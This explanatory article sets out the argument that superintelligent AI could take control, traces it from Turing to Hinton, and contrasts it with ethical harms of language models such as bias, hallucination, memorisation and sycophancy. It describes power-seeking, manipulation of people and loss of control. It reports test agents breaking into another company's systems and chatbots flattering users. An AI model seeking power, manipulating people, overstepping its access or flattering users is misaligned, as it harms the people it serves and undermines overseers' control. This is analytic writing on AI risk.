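# The risk that AI systems smarter than humans take control, and why it is treated separately from AI ethics

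## Two concerns about AI and the terms they use

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain control over human affairs that people did not mean to give and cannot take back. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, described this as a separate risk in an interview on the American television programme PBS NewsHour on 5 May 2023, just after he announced that he was leaving Google. In the transcript that Bennett and Cuevas published, he answers a question about the risks of AI by first discussing fake news, the polarisation that comes from getting people to click on things that make them indignant, and job losses in an economy whose gains might go only to the rich. He mentions bias and discrimination as matters that many other people already discuss. Then he says he wants to talk about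 "a different risk", that of superintelligent AI "taking over control from people".

Everything in the first group was already happening or close to happening in 2023, and most of it involved products that viewers could use themselves. The takeover risk concerns machines that nobody has built. When the interviewer, Geoff Bennett, asked Hinton whether this risk distracted from the first group, Hinton answered that people should work on both.

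### What the terms mean

A *language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and it learns by changing the strengths of those connections, which are stored as numbers. In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers run the network over a very large body of mostly human writing. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. An algorithm then adjusts the connection strengths to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. Hinton helped develop back-propagation, the method behind this adjustment, in a 1986 paper. In May 2023 he told the New Statesman that the network behind ChatGPT had on the order of a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a human brain.

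A *chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, is a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people in conversation. This further training, called *fine-tuning*, uses examples of good answers or rewards for them. The network computes a response that fits the data it learned from, rather than looking up a stored answer, so the response can be fluent but false.

An *AI agent* pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It is usually built around a language model. The model produces a command, and other software carries it out and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce the next command. An agent's errors can cause harm directly, such as by deleting files, whereas a chatbot's errors mostly cause harm when someone believes them.

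*Superintelligence* means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Chess programs have played better than any human for years, but they are far from superintelligent because they can only play chess.

Here, people have *control* of an AI system when they can decide what it does, correct it and switch it off, and would succeed if they tried. A *takeover* ends that control on a large scale. It need not involve robots or an uprising. The term excludes a dictator using obedient AI to oppress a country, because a human would still be in charge. Governments and official bodies tend to use a wider term, *loss of control*, for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI understood what had happened only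 afterwards. This was a serious failure of supervision, but neither term fits it, because OpenAI kept the power to stop its agents.

The word "wants" can be confusing when applied to an AI system, and Bennett asked whether wanting power would require some form of sentience. Hinton declined to bring sentience into the argument. Here, a *goal* is an outcome that a system works towards, changing its actions when something gets in the way. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, though nobody thinks it feels a desire to win. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a system that pursues something else is *misaligned*.

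People most often label the two concerns *AI ethics* and *AI safety*. AI ethics is the research field that studies the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and decisions that nobody is accountable for. Michael Luck, who directed an AI institute at King's College London, told the New Statesman that bias and ethics were more immediate concerns than existential risk, a view shared by many in the field. AI safety is the field that studies how to keep highly capable AI systems aligned, secure and under control.

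These terms name research communities with their own conferences and habits. They don't separate moral questions from technical ones, since a takeover would be a moral matter too, and about as grave as there could be. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011), a handbook chapter by a philosopher and an early theorist of AI risk, includes the safety of AI that approaches human intelligence under ethics, alongside near-term issues and the moral status of machines. So when Hinton calls takeover a different risk, the difference can't be whether ethics applies.

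### The takeover argument in four steps

Writers put the argument in many ways, but most versions contain these claims:

1. AI systems become more capable than people.
2. Such a system may have goals that lead it to seek power.
3. It could succeed.
4. People could not undo the result.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, so a sceptic needs to refute only one, but a defender need not claim that any of them is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that each step had an even chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all four were true would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Some people would find that reassuring, and others would think it intolerable for an event of this size.

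The first step rests on a comparison with other animals. Bostrom (2009) pointed out in *Superintelligence*, a short essay, that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not strong muscles or sharp teeth. If brains gave people their position, something with better brains might take it from them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a friend of Hinton's for decades, did not doubt in 2023 that superhuman AI would exist eventually, but he doubted that it was near. He argued that babies and animals understand how the world works and AI systems did not, so researchers were still missing something big.

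Hinton explained the second step to Bennett with an everyday example. Someone who wants to get to the airport forms a subgoal, such as finding a taxi. An AI system that can form its own subgoals would soon try to get more control, because control helps with nearly every task. Researchers call a goal that serves as a means to other goals an *instrumental goal*. This can happen even if nobody programs the machine to be hostile and the original task is reasonable. The Singularity Institute, an early research group on the problem, likewise dismissed the idea of resentful robots as science fiction. It thought the danger was that AI would be indifferent to people, whose survival depends on scarce resources.

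The investor Marc Andreessen thought this step absurd. He wrote in June 2023 that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This does not answer Hinton, since a chess program is not alive either and still selects moves that lead towards a win. A better objection is that nobody had shown existing systems to have lasting goals of the relevant kind. Hinton more or less granted this when he agreed with the New Statesman interviewer that the motives of existing AI systems, if they had any, were unknown.

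The third step is that a power-seeking system could succeed. Hinton compares it to an adult asking a two-year-old whether it wants peas or cauliflower, when the child does not realise that it could refuse both. A system that had read Machiavelli and every novel ever written, and was better at manipulation than any living politician, might manipulate people just as easily. It would not need a body, because people would act for it. David Barber, who directed the AI centre at University College London, replied that "we don't give these systems the agency they would need" to carry out such threats. That was a fair description of chatbots in 2023, but it has become less accurate because developers have since connected language models to browsers, code editors and company networks, and sell the result as agents.

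The fourth step separates a takeover from an ordinary disaster. If an AI system disabled a power grid for a week, people might die, but the survivors would repair the grid and change the rules. The takeover argument concerns an outcome from which humanity could not recover, which makes it an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Hinton told the New Statesman that people could not just turn the machine off, because "You will be completely dependent on it by then." A society can lose the ability to switch off even a machine that has no cunning, by building everything else on top of it, though it is unclear whether people would let that happen with a system they distrusted.

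Other writers divide the argument differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, defended three claims: that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, that vastly superhuman AI would then have a good chance of following, and that this development could destroy everything people value if uncontrolled and benefit them enormously if controlled. The first two claims concern capability, while the third combines motive, success and permanence. Much of the later disagreement is about those three points, so the four-step version makes it easier to see what a given critic denies.

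### From Turing to Hinton

The idea that machines could take control is older than the technology. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for BBC radio, the British computing pioneer Alan Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that people should expect them to "take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's Victorian satire *Erewhon*. Historians still disagree about how much of this he meant as a joke at the expense of intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Turing did not explain in the talk why a clever machine would end up in charge.

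Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closer to describing a mechanism. He began with an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. He thought this disproved the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) then described two dangers that make each other worse. The first is that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only when it is too late to intervene. The second is that a machine follows its instructions literally. A factory programmed to maximize bottle output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he realized he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games could win on points at the cost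 of national survival if the rules of the game did not match what the country really wanted. Wiener concluded that people who use such machines had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener's warning does not depend on the first of the four steps. He said that machines could outrun human understanding without exceeding human intelligence if they were fast enough. He addressed greater intelligence by comparing machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, he argued, but the two do not go together, so many clever Greek slaves must have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. Wiener called this "a moral problem", and today's division between AI ethics and AI safety would have made little sense to him.

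I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, added that a sufficiently clever machine could design still cleverer ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Good was an optimist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He guessed that it would contain a vast artificial neural network, as today's leading systems do. But he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he offered no method of his own for controlling it.

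Good later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the filmmaker James Barrat quotes a biographical note that Good wrote for an award ceremony in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He gave this reason without arguing for it, so the note is better evidence of what he feared than of what will happen. Neither Turing's talk nor Wiener's article mentioned rivalry between countries.

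Until 2014 the subject was covered mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalism. That year Nick Bostrom, the philosopher from the 2009 essay, published a book also called *Superintelligence*, which combined the existing ideas into one long argument. *Taking superintelligence seriously*, Brundage's (2015) review in the journal *Futures*, says the book first describes the routes by which superintelligence might arrive, then argues that the default outcome would be catastrophic, and then considers possible remedies and why the obvious ones fail. Bostrom's main addition was a general account of motive. He argued that intelligence can serve almost any final goal, and that a wide range of final goals make the same things useful along the way, including self-preservation and resources. Hinton's taxi to the airport is an everyday example of the second point.

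Brundage thought Bostrom's book showed that people could no longer ignore the question, but did not settle how likely a rapid takeover was. He also found few concrete proposals in its chapters on society. Bostrom argued that keeping highly intelligent AI safe is hard enough to justify serious research at once, even if such AI is decades away. Newspaper critics at the time mostly replied that the AI of the day was feeble, which, as Brundage observed, did not address this argument.

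Hinton's contribution in 2023 was mainly a revised date and his own standing, with hardly any new argument. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and would share the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. In 2015 he had suggested that AI would not match the brain until at least 2070. "A few months ago, I suddenly changed my mind," he told an audience in Cambridge in the spring of 2023. He told the New Statesman that he had always expected AI to catch up with the brain but had not expected it to overtake the brain so quickly. LeCun objected that Hinton had only started thinking about these things a couple of months earlier. That was true of Hinton's new timescale but not of his worry, since he had already remarked in 2015 that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

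It is harder to tell how sure Hinton was. He told the same interviewer that his intuition was "we're toast", but also that he was not confident of any of his conclusions, only that there was "not nothing to worry about". The two men who had shared the Turing Award with him disagreed about the risk. Yoshua Bengio, who in 2017 had urged an audience to set aside its fears about AI, signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month halt to developing models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. LeCun called a takeover "very, very low-probability" and thought it rather easy to prevent.

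## How training on human writing causes ethical problems

Most of the ethical problems with chatbots begin in pretraining, when the training algorithm penalises the network for poor predictions. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to whatever came next in the text, so it is close to zero for a confident right prediction and large for a confident wrong one. It depends only on how well the network predicts the writing, not on whether the writing is true, fair or private.

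### Stereotypes

Suppose, as an invented example, that the training text contains 100 sentences beginning "The nurse said that", and that 90 of them continue with "she" and 10 with "he". If the model gives "she" a probability of *q* and "he" the rest, its average penalty over the 100 sentences is

−(0.9 × ln *q* + 0.1 × ln(1 − *q*))

This is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5 and 0.47 when *q* is 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.33, when *q* is 0.9, so training moves the model towards a probability of 0.9, the same share as in the text.

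The software around the model then turns these probabilities into words. If it picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 90 of every 100 nurses will be women. If it always picks the most likely word, all 100 will be women, so the output is more skewed than the text even though the model's probabilities match the text exactly.

Real models can exaggerate the imbalances in their training text. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) studied OLMo 7B, a model whose training text is public. They sampled that text for 220 occupations, counted the gendered words near each job title, and compared the counts with more than 3 million passages generated by three versions of the model. Women outnumbered men in the text for only 28 of the 220 jobs. On a scale from 0 (an even split) to 0.5 (all one sex), the average was 0.25 in the text and 0.35 in the pretrained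 model's output, or roughly a 75–25 split compared with an 85–15 split.

The skew grew even though the model did not always choose the likeliest word, as it did in the nurse example. Thaler and colleagues tried four ways of drawing words at random, and which one they used made little difference. Some of the growth may come from how they counted, since they discarded any passage from the model that mentioned both sexes but did not apply that rule to the training text.

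Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer model, OLMo 3, through pretraining and three rounds of fine-tuning. They asked each of the four versions for short life stories about workers in 15 jobs. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt did not state the worker's sex, and a separate model judged which sex the story implied. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the pretrained version after the first round of fine-tuning, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the pretrained model had written about women half the time, the final version would have done so about 76 per cent of the time.

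The pattern across jobs persisted through all this. With the four versions combined, the odds that a secretary was female were about eight times the odds for an artist, while the odds for a carpenter were less than a hundredth of those for an artist. Even the pretrained OLMo 3 overrepresented women, relative to the American workforce, in nearly all of the 84 jobs that Gadhia and colleagues first looked at, whereas the older OLMo had underrepresented them. The overall balance between the sexes therefore seems to vary a good deal from model to model, while the ranking of jobs seems harder to change. It is also unclear why fine-tuning had the effect it did, since female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones in the first round's examples, and most mentions of the 15 jobs there referred to men.

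A biased model does little harm when it writes a story about a carpenter, but it can harm people when an employer uses it to screen applicants or, in an example of Hinton's, when officials use it to help decide on parole. Men can be disadvantaged too. Gadhia and colleagues cite an audit in which commercial models that ranked CVs consistently favoured female candidates.

### False statements

A model that predicts well has to spread probability over everything that could plausibly come next. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the example of the word "tuna", which could be followed by "sandwich" or "salad". Either word is harmless there, but when the model is completing a statement of someone's birthday, 364 of the 365 plausible dates are false.

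Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved this observation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They imagined a yes-or-no test in which half the statements are true and half are random plausible errors. A language model can take the test by answering "true" whenever it gives a statement more than a certain probability. They showed that the model's error rate when it generates text must be at least about twice its failure rate on the test, provided that wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are realistic on average. A model cannot work out a birthday it has not learned, because birthdays follow no pattern.

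As a rule of thumb, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the text is true. The idea goes back to Turing, who used the number of things that appear once in a sample to estimate how much the sample has missed.

A chatbot could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know". In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. This explanation fits the behaviour,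 but it is an argument about incentives rather than an experimental result, and developers also have commercial reasons to want fewer false answers.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports how often AI models make one kind of false statement, naming software packages that do not exist. Programmers download packages, which are ready-made software components, by name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name. Five models each produced about 40,000 answers, and between 3.63 and 5.02 per cent of the packages they named did not exist, compared with 3.59 per cent for the best model in a comparable test from 2024. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names but the lowest share of answers containing one, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

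Two of those five were small models, and other results are more encouraging. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test on stroke care, OpenAI's o3 gave nine answers with invented information in October 2025, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gave none in June 2026. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, since GPT-5 gave only two in the October round. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) adds that a model with a low overall error rate may still answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. False statements have probably become much rarer in some uses, but programmers still can't trust a package name suggested by a model without checking it.

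### Memorised passages

A model can copy passages that appear many times in its training text, whereas it guesses at facts that appear only once. If the same words always follow the same opening, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives each of those words a probability close to 1, as it would have given "she" if all 100 nurses had been women. Repetition is probably not the whole explanation, and researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some texts and not others.

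Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They gave a model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this every ten characters through the whole book. Even a model that gives every correct token a 90 per cent chance has only a 0.5 per cent chance of getting all 50 right, so a high probability is very unlikely to arise by luck. On books published after the models' training, the method found only copyright notices and popular quotations.

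Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. For Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, only about 0.6 per cent of passages drawn at random from Books3 counted as memorised. But about 91 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* book lay in passages that this model would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts, and 43 per cent in passages that it would reproduce at least half the time. Given the book's first few words, it generated nearly all of the rest. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, was below 0.4 per cent. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial chatbots can also reproduce memorised books, despite their safeguards.

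Models can memorise private information in the same way, because a name followed by an address is a sequence of text like any other. Thaler and colleagues acknowledge that personal data may remain in OLMo's training text even after automatic masking. A test on novels can't measure how often models repeat such data.

### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers call *sycophancy*, comes mainly from fine-tuning. Developers ask people to rate a chatbot's answers, then train it to give more answers like the ones rated highly. If people like being agreed with, the chatbot learns to agree with them more.

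*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49 per cent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged that the writer had behaved badly in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

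They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who talked to the flattering one rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

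How much the flattery affected the relationship is uncertain. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people contrite. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. The experiments show that people prefer flattery, and Cheng and colleagues infer that training on people's ratings has "likely already" made chatbots more flattering. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test it by training a chatbot on those ratings.

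### Remedies and their limits

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) proposed choosing training text more carefully more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when the main trend in the field was towards larger models and more text. "Stochastic" means random, and the parrot stands for a system that produces likely sequences of words without understanding them. The paper asked how big was too big, and recommended that developers weigh the environmental and financial costs first and select and document their data instead of "ingesting everything on the web". It became a standard early account of the harms of language models, and its authors were prominent in the political quarrel of 2023.

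Selecting the training text works for some problems, such as copying. Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only widely copied passages in tests by Cooper and colleagues, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. Selection does much less to prevent falsehoods, because the birthday argument applies even when the text contains no errors. Accurate text about nurses will also still mention more women than men, since most nurses are women.

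Fine-tuning can change how often a model writes about men and women overall without removing its stereotypes about jobs, as it did with OLMo 3. It can also overcorrect. The final version of the older OLMo wrote about women more often than men in most occupations. Better prompts can also leave the stereotypes in place. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), asking Llama 3 8B to reason step by step reduced its measured bias, but its stereotypes about jobs still correlated at 0.97 or higher with those of the pretrained model.

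Kalai and colleagues propose changing the tests to reduce false answers. Each question would state a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. An answer with exactly a 90 per cent chance of being right would then earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points on average, the same as "I don't know", and a less certain answer would lose points on average. This would only help if it applied to the well-known tests on which developers compete. Flattery is harder to train away, because developers would be correcting it with the same ratings that encouraged it.

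Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require audits before release. An audit of a finished chatbot can measure a skew but can't show which stage of training produced it. Gadhia and colleagues could trace the stages only because OLMo 3's developer publishes the model's intermediate versions, which most companies don't. Flattery is also hard to identify in a single answer. If someone admits to a mistake and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them, the reply may be correct. An auditor needs many such cases, and people's judgments of them, to see that the chatbot tends to favor the user.

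Legal liability works best when somebody clearly owns the material used to train a model, as copyright holders do. Cooper and colleagues point out that a court could order the destruction of an infringing model. As of January 2026, the courts had not settled whether training a model, or the model itself, infringes copyright. Ahmed and colleagues describe two American rulings that training can be fair use, within limits, and a German ruling, then under appeal, that a memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Authors also find it difficult to sue as a group, because models memorise some books almost completely and others hardly at all. Liability is poorly suited to flattery, because the flattered user is satisfied and the person who loses out may be a friend who never gets an apology.

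### What these harms do not require

Training on human text can cause harm even when the system is less capable than people. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predict each word from the two before it. When such a model completes "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", it uses only the words "out of" both times. It therefore has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and on average it will be wrong at least half the time. More capable models do better at this and many other tasks, but capability does not reduce every harm. For example, the 70-billion-connection version of Llama 3.1 memorised far more of its training text than the 8-billion version.

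These harms also don't require a system with aims of its own. In the nurse example, the model writes "she" because that word is more likely, not to bring about some outcome. Flattery comes closest to being an exception, since fine-tuning rewards the chatbot for winning approval. But the harm occurs even if fine-tuning has only made agreeable answers more probable. The chatbot doesn't have to notice that a user is unconvinced and try something else, as a system with the goal of being liked would.

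## How AI could become more capable than humans

A takeover would require AI systems that can outdo people who are trying to stop them, whereas a chatbot can flatter or mislead people without being cleverer than they are. In his 2014 book, Bostrom described three ways for a machine to be superintelligent. A *speed* superintelligence thinks as a person does, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A *collective* superintelligence consists of a great many individually unremarkable minds that together achieve far more than any existing organisation. A *quality* superintelligence can understand things that people never would, however long they had. Bostrom compared this to the gap between humans and other animals.

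Speed and number are the easiest to increase, since a developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. In October 2026 more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four AI agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These agents fail too often to amount to a collective superintelligence. But a company can add copies in minutes, while training more human researchers takes years.

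### Copies that learn together

Hinton's change of mind in 2023 had a lot to do with how digital models share knowledge. People pass on knowledge slowly. He told a conference that May that if he learned a lot of quantum mechanics, getting someone else to understand it would be a long and painful process. Digital copies of a model don't have this problem because "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," as Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*.

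Suppose a thousand identical copies of a neural network each read a different text. Each copy calculates how to adjust its connections to predict its text better. Software then averages the adjustments and applies the result to every copy, so the copies remain identical and each has learned something from all thousand texts. This works because a given connection does the same job in every copy. No two human brains match in this way, so a person has to put knowledge into sentences, and the listener has to rebuild it from them.

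Hinton thought this was why GPT-4 could know perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person, even though it has far fewer connections than a brain. He compared it to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss.

However, the pooling happens during training. Developers normally keep a chatbot's connections fixed while people are using it, so what one copy works out in a conversation doesn't reach the others unless the developer later trains on that conversation. Hinton's argument is also much stronger for the claim that AI could know more than humans than for the claim that it could reason better.

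### The intelligence explosion

In Good's intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI sooner, and so on. Whether this would happen depends on how long each improvement takes compared with the one before.

Suppose the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second doubling then takes 8.4 months, the third takes 5.9 months, and so on. The total never exceeds 12 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many doublings there are. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the one before, the fourth takes almost 21 months and progress keeps slowing. The table gives the total time in months.

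| Doublings completed | Capability | Each takes 0.7 times as long | Each takes the same time | Each takes 1.2 times as long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2× | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4× | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 8× | 26 | 36 | 44 |
| 5 | 32× | 33 | 60 | 89 |
| 10 | about 1,000× | 39 | 120 | 312 |

No real process doubles without limit, so the 40 months are not a prediction. The important question is how many doublings would happen before some limit stopped them. It is also unclear what doubling capability means, because intelligence has no natural unit. After two doublings, only six months separate the fastest of the three cases from the slowest, so an observer could easily mistake one for another.

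Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, has studied what might set off such a loop. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he puts the number of top human researchers behind today's biggest AI advances in the "double digits". A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. Little is known about how much this would speed up progress. Research based on interviews with AI researchers estimated that progress would be two to 20 times as fast, while Davidson's own work suggests that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year.

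### What decides whether progress speeds up

In a simple model, the ratio depends on how much each doubling speeds up research and how much harder the next doubling is. If research goes twice as fast after each doubling, but the next doubling needs 1.4 times as much research, the next doubling takes 1.4 ÷ 2 = 0.7 times as long. If it needs 2.4 times as much research, it takes 1.2 times as long. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same comparison in a more general model and finds that the switch to self-amplifying growth need not come at any particular level of capability. It also finds that several companies can form a self-amplifying system by sharing improvements, even if none of them would be self-amplifying alone.

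Experiments limit how much AI can speed up research, because they take time however clever the researcher is. Suppose half of research time goes on thinking and coding, which AI speeds up, and half on waiting for experiments, which it does not. Doubling the speed of thinking and coding saves only a quarter of the total time, so research goes 1.33 times as fast rather than twice as fast. The ratio then rises from 0.7 to 1.4 ÷ 1.33 = 1.05, and there is no explosion. Further doublings would help even less, because waiting would take up a growing share of the remaining time.

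Computing power may also limit how quickly AI improves. AI systems doing research need chips to run on and to carry out experiments, and chip factories and power stations take years to build. These systems might get around this by finding ways to train models with less computing power or to learn more from small experiments. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists energy, data and human decisions as other possible limits, and notes that "Positive feedback does not imply runaway growth."

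Economists have started to quantify the loop. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe each link by its *elasticity*, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 per cent, and show that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around the loop. As an invented example, suppose that making AI 1 per cent better raises research output by 0.8 per cent, and that raising research output by 1 per cent makes AI 0.5 per cent better. The product is 0.4, so an initial 1 per cent improvement in AI leads to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, and the gains fade away. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

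A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. The researchers also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might become very good at the tests used in AI research without improving much at other valuable work. An explosion in such narrow capabilities would matter less for a takeover, which would also require skill at dealing with people and institutions.

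### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the horizon was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

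These figures make the trend look more precise than it is. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimates for older models. Estimates for the most capable models are even less certain. Lee notes that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest available.

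A doubling also represents more progress at some points on the scale than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes, but longer tasks got steadily harder. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early gains less impressive and the more recent ones more impressive.

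Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's original tasks had answers a computer could mark and involved no other agents, and that few of them penalized mistakes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low standard and that intelligence involves more than skill at software. He is right about both, although a system good only at software could still speed up AI research.

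*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of METR's tests, released on 20 November 2026, which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models did worse on work that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

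The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one index. iXBT reports that the best models' score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, or by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's own version of the index. The technology writer Ramez Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon at 80 per cent success. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own trend. Progress at that steady rate is fast but not explosive.

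Naam mainly argues that test results greatly overstate what AI can do at work. Using internal company data, he estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The task lengths projected from test scores were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The 16-minute estimate already includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

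The same kind of data looks more impressive at a lower standard of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Naam finds that the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on tests implied. Some of that slowness may come from the choice of tasks. OpenAI warns that researchers may hand over different tasks as the agents improve, and if those tasks are harder, the success rate understates the progress.

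### AI's effect on AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures on its AI-assisted research. In June 2026 it reported that its typical engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, according to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In September it said that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Both percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

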